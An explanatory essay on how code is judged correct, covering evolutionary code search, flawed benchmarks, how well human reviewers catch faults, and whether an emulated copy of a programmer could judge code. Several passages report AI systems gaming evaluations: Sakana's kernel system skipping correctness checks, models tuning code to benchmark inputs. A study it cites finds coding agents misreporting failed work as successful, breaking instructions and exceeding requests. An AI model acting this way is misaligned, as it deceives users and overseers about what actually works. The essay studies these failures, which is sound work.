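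Readability also mattered in the scheduling project, where Google preferred AlphaEvolve to a trained neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug the short formula it produced. AlphaEvolve can already use a rudimentary simulated reviewer, a separate language model that grades candidates on qualities like simplicity that are hard to capture in a scoring function.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had also cut the excess data written by Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had taken people months. Others have built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

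AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) write in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that every customer must supply a starting program and an evaluator. With these, the payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. That is about 285 candidates a day, far more than a person could read carefully.

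A better score from the evaluator may not make the product much faster for users. JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) describes a trial on indexing, the background work that lets the company's programming tools search a project. Most sessions of more than 50 rounds improved the score on an artificial benchmark by 15 to 20 per cent. The engineers then put five candidates into the full product, and two were significantly faster. The best reduced indexing time from 17.4 seconds to 16.6, or 4.6 per cent, while another took 17.5. In its announcement, Google nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve with improving the performance of JetBrains' tools "by over 15-20%", which is the figure for the artificial benchmark.

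### When the evaluation is at fault

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported the company's claim of speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. Outside users soon tried the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

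Sakana AI then examined its evaluation and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the code and, in a number of cases, avoided the correctness check, according to a company statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, fixed the evaluation and began revising its results. According to Techmeme's summary of a report in Nikkei Asia, its chief executive, David Ha, said that the real gain would probably be closer to 10 to 100 per cent, which would make the kernels at most twice as fast.

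The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reported kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduced a stricter benchmark. Sakana AI's published archive of about 30,000 kernels still needed screening. Before comparing its own kernels with the archive, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) checked the fastest entry for each problem and moved on to the next whenever one gamed the test.

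This evaluation had both a reference program and a timer. People found the problem by running the kernels themselves. Like Critticall, the search had kept whatever scored best, regardless of why.

Honest mistakes in an evaluation can also make its results very inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench in May 2026 and found that the standard test inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel that went wrong on negative numbers could pass. One kernel that skipped the required calculation had passed with an apparent speed-up of 374 times. They added tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs.

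The other weakness was an unnecessarily slow reference program. Recent Nvidia chips have a faster mode that rounds more coarsely. One line of code turns it on in PyTorch, but the standard comparison left it off. On tasks of medium difficulty, turning it on reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 times to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it to 0.85. Over all tasks, the two corrections together reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, and no other model did better.

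These scores understate what a full optimisation system can do, since each model wrote its kernels without seeing any timings. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 52 per cent of the easiest tasks. But the correction is strikingly large given that both weaknesses were in plain sight, and someone still had to think to ask whether anyone would run PyTorch with the fast mode off.

### Expert speed-ups and shortcuts

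Agents have quickly become better at speeding up real software projects. In each task of the GSO benchmark, an agent receives a code base and a sample script, and succeeds if its change passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 per cent of the expert's speed-up. When Shetty and colleagues introduced GSO in 2025, no model succeeded on more than 5 per cent of tasks in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25 per cent, according to GSO's winter update. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 44.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scores 40.2 per cent in the results collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*.

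Several agents together do even better. Chen and colleagues pooled ten public submissions on 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency for which the expert's change had held up in every rerun. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of these tasks, and at least one was faster than the original code on 449.

Some of the apparent successes are shortcuts. Under the instructions reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, the code should be functionally equivalent to the original and not tuned to the specific inputs in the script. Some models tune it to those inputs anyway, and GSO's leaderboard now has a second column of scores with penalties for detected cases.

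It isn't always possible to tell from the code alone whether a program has been fitted to the benchmark that measures it. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on twelve optimisation tasks, and a few of the largest speed-ups came from programs fitted to the benchmark's own way of checking them. Yet engineers often tailor a program to the data it will actually handle, and this can be good practice. Cui and colleagues used automatic screening and hidden tests to find suspicious cases, then relied on expert judgement for the borderline ones.

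The mailing-list function could raise the same difficulty. Suppose a new version is extremely fast because it assumes that the old rows contain no duplicates and checks only rows added since last week. The same code, with the same timings, is a sensible improvement if the programmer runs it every week on the same list, but it will leave duplicates behind if colleagues also use it on lists of their own.

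### Which decisions need a person

Very little of this work needs a person while the search is running. A machine can generate the candidates, reject those whose results differ from the old version's and rank the rest by speed. JetBrains' engineers remained responsible for the benchmark, the review of promising candidates and the decision to release.

The benchmark can take the most effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints that the system needed to reach valid solutions. They often recognised a constraint only after seeing results that broke it, just as the mailing-list programmer recognised the one about capital letters only after seeing row 3.

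For a small function, the programmer has to answer only a few questions, such as whether order matters, whether other people use the function and how much memory it can take up. A simulated programmer might answer some of these correctly. Once they are answered, the machine can try thousands of versions without interrupting anyone. The programmer needs to look again when the comparison shows a kind of difference that the answers don't cover, when a speed-up seems too large to be real, and before the winning version replaces the old one.

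## How accurate is the real programmer as a judge?

A programmer who reviews the winning version before it replaces the old one has two jobs. The first is to decide what the software should do, for instance that the list should keep Rosa's newer record. Nobody else can overrule that decision, although the programmer may revise it after seeing more output. The second is to inspect the program to see whether it does what they want, and the programmer can get this wrong.

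Suppose the version of the mailing-list function that keeps a table of addresses looks up each address in lower case but adds new ones as typed. On the four-row list it catches both duplicates. But if Rosa had first signed up as Rosa@example.org, the table would contain a capital R, a later look-up of rosa@example.org would find nothing, and Rosa would get every mailing twice. A programmer who cares a lot about capital letters could still read this code and approve it. A human oracle could plausibly be both sound and complete, as Barr and colleagues allowed, when making decisions about intent, but not when inspecting code.

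### What programmers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, taken from public logs. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which the user corrected the agent or complained. Two experts checked 200 of these episodes and judged 93 per cent genuine.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
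|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | built infinite scrolling when the user wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | announced a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | broke a feature that used to work |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | blamed the cache for a fault in one file |
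| Did more than the user asked | 10.2% | edited code in reply to a question |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | used an incorrect path |

The shares total more than 100 per cent because some episodes belong in several rows. The two most common complaints are about what the user had said or meant, and the user is the authority on both. In 44 per cent of the misread requests, the user had left an important gap and the agent had filled it with a plausible guess. Most users seem to know what they want once they see the output. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied over a quarter of these sessions, the most common type of user keeps a stable goal and corrects details.

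The logs provide much less evidence of how well programmers inspect code. They omit faults that users fixed without comment, as Tang and colleagues point out, and faults that nobody noticed. Complaints about faulty code made up a shrinking share of the total between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have been writing better code, but the remaining faults may also have been harder to see.

### Four maintainers and 296 machine-written changes

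In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a direct comparison of expert review and automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, each with tests that decide whether a change resolves it. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models for 95 issues. They worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

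The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as the score to expect for good work from these reviewers, and divided the models' scores by it.

If a model's changes pass the tests on 70 of 100 issues and the maintainers accept 34 of those changes, the raw gap between the test score and the maintainers' score is 36 points. Dividing 34 by 0.68 raises the maintainers' score to 50 and narrows the gap to 20 points. In the real data, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

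The division is exact only if the maintainers reject good machine-written changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. Suppose they also accept a tenth of the bad changes that pass the tests. Then the number of good changes, g, satisfies

0.68g + 0.1 × (70 − g) = 34

and g is about 47 rather than 50. In that case METR's adjustment would be slightly too generous to the models.

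The maintainers were not necessarily wrong to reject 32 per cent of the human changes. On average they rated the human changes about 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. They also lacked the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review, and a project's standards can change over the years. Still, two groups of competent people disagreed on about a third of the changes.

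The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). They accepted barely more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of the Anthropic models. Some rejected changes had real bugs that the tests had missed, so the maintainers were doing more than enforcing style.

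METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers, since each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the change after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap could be quite different for current agents. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the evidence is weak. For models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

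### When the tests reject good programs

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this by showing maintainers 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid change had failed the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much bigger problem among the hard tasks. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The two results are compatible because METR's sample was small and came from only three projects. If wrongful rejections are more common than METR's check suggested, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than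 24 points.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. One task, from the project pylint, was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked features missing from the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

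People wrote these tests, usually to confirm one particular change, and the tests are a poor way to judge a different solution to the same problem. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed every task to remove flaws like these.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and two teams then examined the flagged tasks separately. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. The teams differed most over tests that were too weak to reject incomplete solutions. The engineers gave this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted researchers in 4.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on an estimate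 that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Careful inspection sometimes produces no verdict. For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), researchers inspected 77 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests but looked suspicious. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the remaining 51.

### How often people notice a fault

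None of these studies can measure how often a reviewer misses a fault, because that requires programs whose correctness the experimenter already knows. Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues ran such an experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). They showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion here is a line of code that checks the function's output. Half of the assertions were wrong because they would reject some correct outputs. The participants recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

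The hardest case involved duplicates. The function takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion builds its own answer by keeping every value in the first list that also appears in the second, but it doesn't remove repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, while the assertion's answer contains two. Of those who saw this assertion, 10 per cent noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one approved it.

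These error rates would make a review less useful than it sounds. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer performs like the average participant. The reviewer accepts about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions falls only from 10 per cent to about 7. The reviewer also rejects 28 assertions, of which 23 were fine. (People may reject less often when faults are rare, so this is a rough guide.)

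Neither experience nor familiarity with Python or language models made a detectable difference. Adding a plain-language explanation didn't help overall, and explanations that left something out seemed to do harm. Accuracy was 54 per cent with these incomplete explanations and 63 per cent with no explanation, yet participants felt more confident with the incomplete ones. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did best when they could match each part of the assertion to a phrase in the function's description. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition.

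The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain, which might well be subtler. The functions were also much shorter than most real programs, and participants could read the code but had no project around it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) similarly describes how developers in ordinary work tend to skim generated code when they should be tracing what it does, and to accept code that looks right.

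A reviewer's verdict can also depend on who supposedly wrote the program. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four security flaws. Models had written both repairs, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of them. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human repair, and a few admitted that they switched because of its supposed author.

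Programmers can also spend longer reviewing code without checking it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as a model's work. The label made them look at complex passages for up to 60 per cent longer, but they scanned the code no more closely. The experiment didn't measure how many faults they found.

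### What a verdict costs

Kaufman and Murali's participants spent roughly 100 seconds on each assertion, or about two minutes when they correctly identified a wrong one. At 100 seconds per verdict, one person would need nearly eight hours without breaks to check the 285 candidates a day in Klarna's optimisation project, and would still make errors at the rates above.

Some outputs take more effort to judge than others. Afshan and McMinn (2011), in *An Investigation into Qualitative Human Oracle Costs*, note that automatic tools fill fields such as names and dates with arbitrary-looking values that testers find hard to understand. Our programmer can see at a glance that rosa@example.org and Rosa@example.org are the same address. Comparing kQ7vx@zzw.qp with kq7vx@zzw.qp takes longer, though the question is the same. Better tools can make each verdict easier, but the number of verdicts still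 grows with the amount of code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked this growth at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

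| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Quality did not obviously drop. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and fixes didn't become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had caught little, or the automated reviewers caught enough. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain.

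*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects on GitHub. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, compared with less than 30 per cent of those from people who run fleets of agents.

### Scoring a copy against fallible verdicts

Anyone who builds a simulated programmer has to compare it with the real one's recorded verdicts. A record like this company's would be a poor source, because about half of its pull requests had only approvals without comments. Some reviewers presumably read the code carefully and found nothing to say, while others barely looked. The record doesn't show which approvals were careful, and a model trained on it may mostly learn to approve.

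Even a careful programmer makes occasional slips, which limit how well a copy can score. Suppose a programmer gives the verdict they would stand by on reflection nine times in ten, and otherwise slips at random. A copy that always gave the considered verdict would match the programmer's recorded verdicts 90 per cent of the time. A copy that slipped equally often, but independently, would match them only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A score well below 100 per cent may therefore reflect the programmer's inconsistency more than any defect in the copy. Having the programmer judge some programs twice would give a rough measure of that inconsistency.

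Mistakes that people make consistently are worse, because a simulated programmer matches people more closely if it makes them too. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, a judge who approved every assertion without reading it would have agreed with the participants' verdicts about 62 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a judge who was right about every assertion, who would have agreed about 61 per cent of the time.

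Replacing the human verdicts with test results doesn't guarantee a sound score. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) re-examined a finding that language models reject more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. The published checking code for one benchmark had never run the benchmark's assertions. In Farrag's main analysis, asking for explanations and fixes raised false rejects by 5.4 percentage points, and the increase was 2.2 points when disputed labels were settled individually.

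The mailing-list programmer's two jobs should be scored differently. The programmer's answer is the only standard available for whether to keep Rosa's newer record, so a good copy should match it. But a tester can first run the function with Rosa@example.org to check whether it handles capital letters. If a copy were scored only on agreement with the programmer, it would lose a point for noticing a bug the programmer missed.

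## Would a perfect copy of the programmer be a good enough judge?

An exact copy of the programmer would remove the scoring problem. It would respond to every candidate program as the programmer would, but it would also miss the same bugs. Nobody has built such a copy, so the evidence consists of arguments and thought experiments. These are still useful, because better modelling can't remove a fault that even an exact copy has.

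### Workers who need no training

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how someone might make an emulation, which it calls an upload. Scientists would first learn how small parts of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change as they interact. They would then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run the whole model on a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as an engineer can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding the program. Hanson assumes only that the model would behave like the original in general, which is a weaker assumption than a perfect copy.

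Copying would change skilled work because a copy already has the original's training. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied. Her copies can start earning at once, and they might become a large share of all contract lawyers. They would also think alike. Hanson expects this to be a handicap in creative trades but possibly an advantage in contract law, where standardised workers can build a shared reputation. Judging programs is more like contract law in this respect, since every program should be held to the same standard.

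Running faster would change the work even more. *Em Software Results*, an excerpt from a draft of Hanson's book on emulations, describes a hypothetical engineer who runs at a million times human speed. This engineer could do a century of work in 53 minutes, and so could write a huge system alone. Short-lived copies of the engineer could look for bugs, fix them, explain the fixes to the main copy and then end or retire. Customers might still want outsiders to test the result.

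The finished book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), puts a copy's typical speed at a thousand times that of a human. At that speed, a copy could give each of Klarna's 285 daily candidates 100 seconds of its own time and finish in less than half a minute. If it gave each one an hour, it would finish in 17 minutes.

The book describes a judge that answers only yes or no. Two temporary copies go into a "safe" that lets out one bit of information, so that one party can show another that they would agree if they knew a secret. A software supplier could use this to let a copy of our programmer read confidential code and report only "accept" or "reject".

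Competition selects Hanson's emulated engineers from the most productive people available, but our simulated programmer must be a copy of the person who made the request, however well or badly that person reads code.

### Defining the right answer by what a person would conclude

Copies could also help define what counts as correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying what is good by describing how to find it out. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tried to make this precise enough to serve as the goal of an AI system.

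*Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary on LessWrong, describes putting an emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The two main parts of the definition are a mathematical description of one person's brain and a description of an unlimited computer that the person can use. With that computer, the person could build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues and think for centuries before answering. The AI would only have to reason about the likely answer, without running any of this, much as people can predict that the emulated person wouldn't favour torture.

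By this method, the correct mailing-list function is the one our programmer would choose after unlimited thought. A commenter on Christiano's summary showed that such a definition can determine the right answer without helping anyone find it, even though it resembles the perfect oracle in Barr and colleagues' survey. Suppose the definition contained a cryptographic hash of the brain scan instead of the scan itself. A hash is a short code computed from data, and recovering the data from it can take an impossibly long search. The definition would still pick out the same person, but an AI that couldn't do the search would learn nothing from it about what that person wants. Someone else had suggested that the AI could use people's understanding of one another or ask them directly, which in this case means going back to the real programmer.

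Christiano considered the 2012 definition the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible, but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In 2014 he proposed *approval-directed agents*, which make more modest use of a person's judgement. A later note, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines such an agent as one that chooses the action a that maximises V(a), where V(a) is how good the human operator would consider a to be, upon reflection. A goal-directed system would instead be given a formula for good outcomes and choose whatever it expected to lead to them.

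The approval rule describes a simulated programmer fairly well. The action is to hand over a particular program, and V is the model's prediction of the programmer's rating. In a small coding example from Christiano, a function used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. Christiano could instead have labelled some cases "method A" or "method B" and trained a model to predict the label, with the option of referring uncertain cases to him.

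An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano accepted this limit of the method because a slightly wrong model of approval would probably make the system unhelpful, while a slightly wrong goal could make it work against its user. How well this reasoning holds up when a system searches hard for approval is a separate problem.

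Even a perfect copy of the programmer isn't a good enough judge if it only says which program is better, because the system then can't weigh a rare disaster. Christiano's example is a bridge that may collapse. In the mailing list case, a fast version of the function might have a 1 per cent chance of deleting the whole list, while a slow version is safe. The programmer would know which outcome to expect after studying the code, but the system doesn't. If the programmer rates the better version 1 and the other 0, the fast version has an expected rating of 0.99 and the slow one 0.01, so the system picks the fast one. If the programmer instead gives 1 to a fast version that works, 0.995 to the slow one and 0 to a deleted list, the system picks the slow version, because its rating of 0.995 beats the fast version's expected 0.99.

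### Fitting a copy to someone's chat logs

Without a brain scanner, someone could try to build the copy from a record of the person's behaviour. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this in a discussion under *Using computers to find a cure*, a LessWrong post about what a very powerful optimisation program could do. Such a program takes a precisely defined set of possibilities and a formula for scoring them, and returns the highest-scoring one. Typing in "cure cancer" would achieve nothing, because that specifies neither the set nor the formula.

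The post's author asked how people might realistically use such a program and what mistakes they would make. Wei Dai proposed searching possible neural networks for the one whose behaviour best matches recordings of a particular person, perhaps chat logs. That model of a mind would then be used to help build an AI with the right values.

The author replied that the first step would probably produce a network that "hard-wires a lot of the recorded behaviour" without doing anything interesting. Real brains are noisy, so a network designed to average out the noise and store the data would match the recordings better than even an ideal model of a brain would.

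Suppose again that a programmer makes a random mistake one time in ten. Someone records 1,000 of the programmer's yes-or-no verdicts and scores three models by how often they match those verdicts.

| Model | Agreement on the recorded verdicts | Agreement on new programs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, which makes its own random slips | 82% | 82% |
| Copy that never slips | 90% | 90% |
| Table of the recorded verdicts, with coin tosses for anything else | 100% | 50% |

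An optimiser that sees only the recordings picks the table. Scoring the models on verdicts that the search never saw would eliminate the table, but the exact copy would still lose to the one that never slips. For a judge, this second result is welcome, since the programmer presumably wants the verdicts they would stand by. It also shows that the best match to a person's behaviour needn't be a faithful model of the person. (Whether models fitted to real recordings avoid hard-wiring is something experiments can measure.)

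Wei Dai was more worried about the second step. Someone using a model of their own mind to answer deep questions could easily come up with "self-mindhacks", philosophical insights that seem convincing but are false. The person might then give the AI the wrong values or adopt a crazy philosophy. The author was less concerned, partly because nonsense in technical fields doesn't work.

For software, that reply covers only part of the problem. If a copy argues that a function catches every duplicate, the programmer can run the function and see. But if the copy has thought about mailing lists for a very long time and concludes that anyone who signs up twice wants every email twice, no test can refute that. The programmer is also badly placed to resist the argument, because someone with exactly the same mind has already accepted it.

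### What the copy doesn't know

A perfect copy removes delay and fatigue. The operator can save the programmer's state on a good morning and start every review from there. The remaining errors come from what the programmer knew and believed that morning.

Extra time would correct some of the copy's mistakes. A programmer who skims the function that mishandles capital letters may approve it, but with an hour might think to test it on Rosa's two addresses in both orders. The copy would have to realise that it needs the hour, though. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and an exact copy of one of them would be no better at telling which verdicts to reconsider.

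False beliefs are harder to correct by thinking. If our programmer believes that every sorting routine leaves equal entries in their original order, the copy will believe it too. It may reread the code for a subjective week without testing a long list, because it sees no reason to. A thousand copies started from the same state would share the belief.

Other errors come from facts that neither the programmer nor the copy knows. Rows 1 and 3 of the mailing list might belong to one Rosa who changed her surname, or to two relatives who share an address. If they belong to two relatives, the newer row isn't a correction of the older one. The programmer and the copy can both write to Rosa and ask, but if her answer takes a day, a copy that runs a thousand times faster either stops until it arrives or experiences a wait of nearly three years.

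The copy also lacks whatever the programmer has learned since it was made. Suppose it was made on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague mentions to the programmer that the list now goes to a printer, who needs it in alphabetical order. The programmer would now accept a version that sorts, while the copy would still reject it. Somebody can brief the copy, but only after noticing that the remark matters. People often absorb such things without recognising them as requirements, and Hanson observed in a 1994 essay that most learning in most jobs comes from watching and working with others.

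A commenter on Christiano's 2012 proposal raised the same problem on a larger scale, saying that the definition might become obsolete as people change because it starts from the brain of a person living now. Christiano answered that the emulated person could use the unlimited computer to simulate the kinds of people humans later become. The programmer's copy has no such computer, and to simulate next Tuesday's conversation in the office, it would also need to know a great deal about the programmer's colleagues.

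Even with the same knowledge, the copy is in a different situation from the programmer. It won't have to maintain the program or apologise to Omar for a duplicate mailing. It may also work out that it is a copy. Discussing the 2012 proposal, Christiano remarked that people who discovered they existed only in a hypothetical might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter thought that a person shut in a box for life to answer one obvious moral question might become resentful, fall ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person in the proposal could make the environment very pleasant. A copy assigned to read mailing-list functions has less control over its surroundings, and it will get bored if the programmer is easily bored.

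### Whose decision is it?

The programmer has authority over what the software should do, and it isn't obvious that a copy inherits it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, discusses a similar case in which Dave's brain is scanned without damage, leaving BioDave with the original body and DigiDave in the computer. Chalmers says the natural view is that BioDave is still Dave and keeps certain rights to Dave's possessions and friends, while DigiDave has some rights, but not those. Philosophers disagree about whether DigiDave is also Dave, and Chalmers has no settled opinion.

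On the natural view, a copy's verdict is extremely good evidence of what the programmer wants, but the decision remains the programmer's. This matters most when the programmer hasn't yet formed a wish. Before row 3 turned up, our programmer had no view about capital letters. Two identical copies might form different views if one first saw a complaint about missing mail and the other a complaint about duplicate mail. Each would be reacting as the programmer would have in its place. Neither would have misread the programmer's intent, because the programmer had none on this point when the copies were made.

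If one copy accepts a program and the other rejects it, making the copies more accurate won't resolve the disagreement. Someone has to choose, and the obvious person is the one who owns the list and will send the mail.

### Drift and restarting

A copy becomes less like the programmer the longer it works. At a thousand times human speed, it gains 8,000 hours of experience in an eight-hour day, about four years of full-time work, while the programmer lives through one day. After four years of reviewing mailing-list functions, the copy will probably have strong opinions about them that the programmer hasn't formed.

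Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries an emulation would no longer be able to compete with younger ones. An emulation running at a million times human speed would experience three centuries in less than three hours.

The simple remedy is to start again from the saved state. In *The Age of Em*, temporary copies called *spurs* do most of the work. They start fresh each working day and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks take about an hour of subjective time. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but gives up the chance to learn from the task.

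Suppose a copy needs 20 minutes to understand a project and then 100 seconds to judge each program. A copy that lasts an hour spends a third of its time understanding the project and judges 24 programs. One that lasts eight hours spends about 4 per cent of its time understanding the project and judges 276. Copies that last only an hour stay more like the programmer, but each new one repeats the same avoidable mistake.

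It is better to save the copy again after its first 20 minutes and restart from there. This works well for things like learning where the files are. Hanson expects emulations to train one copy and then duplicate it, and to be able to afford a saved state every five subjective minutes.

Deciding which later changes to keep is harder. Suppose that after 500 programs the copy starts rejecting any function longer than 30 lines. It may have learned that long functions hide more bugs, or it may just be tired of reading them. Restarting the copy would remove the habit in either case. The real programmer could review some of the rejected functions and decide whether to keep the habit, but the copy was supposed to save the programmer that time.

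Christiano saw a related danger in asking what someone would say after thinking for a very long time, since the thinking might change their priorities. For approval-directed agents, Christiano preferred something like the answer the person would give after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. This suggests running a programmer's copy only briefly and starting it from a fairly recent saved state. The programmer changes too, so even a copy that never drifted would eventually have different priorities from the programmer's.

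### If the copy is conscious

Deleting a copy after an hour's work may harm someone. Chalmers divides philosophers into two camps on whether an emulation would have experiences. *Biological* theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer can have it. *Functionalists* hold that it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so a properly organised computer can have it. If the biological theorists are right, an emulation could say it was bored without experiencing anything.

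Chalmers thinks functionalism is closer to the truth. Nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness or how silicon could, and there is no known difference in principle that would allow only one of them to do so.

Chalmers supports this with an argument from gradual replacement. Imagine replacing one person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves the same throughout, and goes on claiming to be conscious. By the end the whole brain is artificial, and the person's consciousness must have done one of three things:

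- It vanished suddenly. Then replacing some tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, took away all experience at once, which seems extremely unlikely.
- It faded gradually. Then there was a period when the person had lost, say, all colour from their vision but sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience.
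- It remained, which Chalmers considers by far the most plausible. In that case a complete emulation with the same organisation is conscious as well.

The argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. It also rejects the first two possibilities only as implausible, so someone convinced that consciousness requires biology can still accept one of them. Chalmers concedes that both remain logically possible, and no instrument detects consciousness directly. Still, the argument applies to any emulation exact enough to be the ideal judge, and the more closely a copy reproduces the programmer's mind, the harder it is to dismiss the possibility that it has the programmer's feelings.

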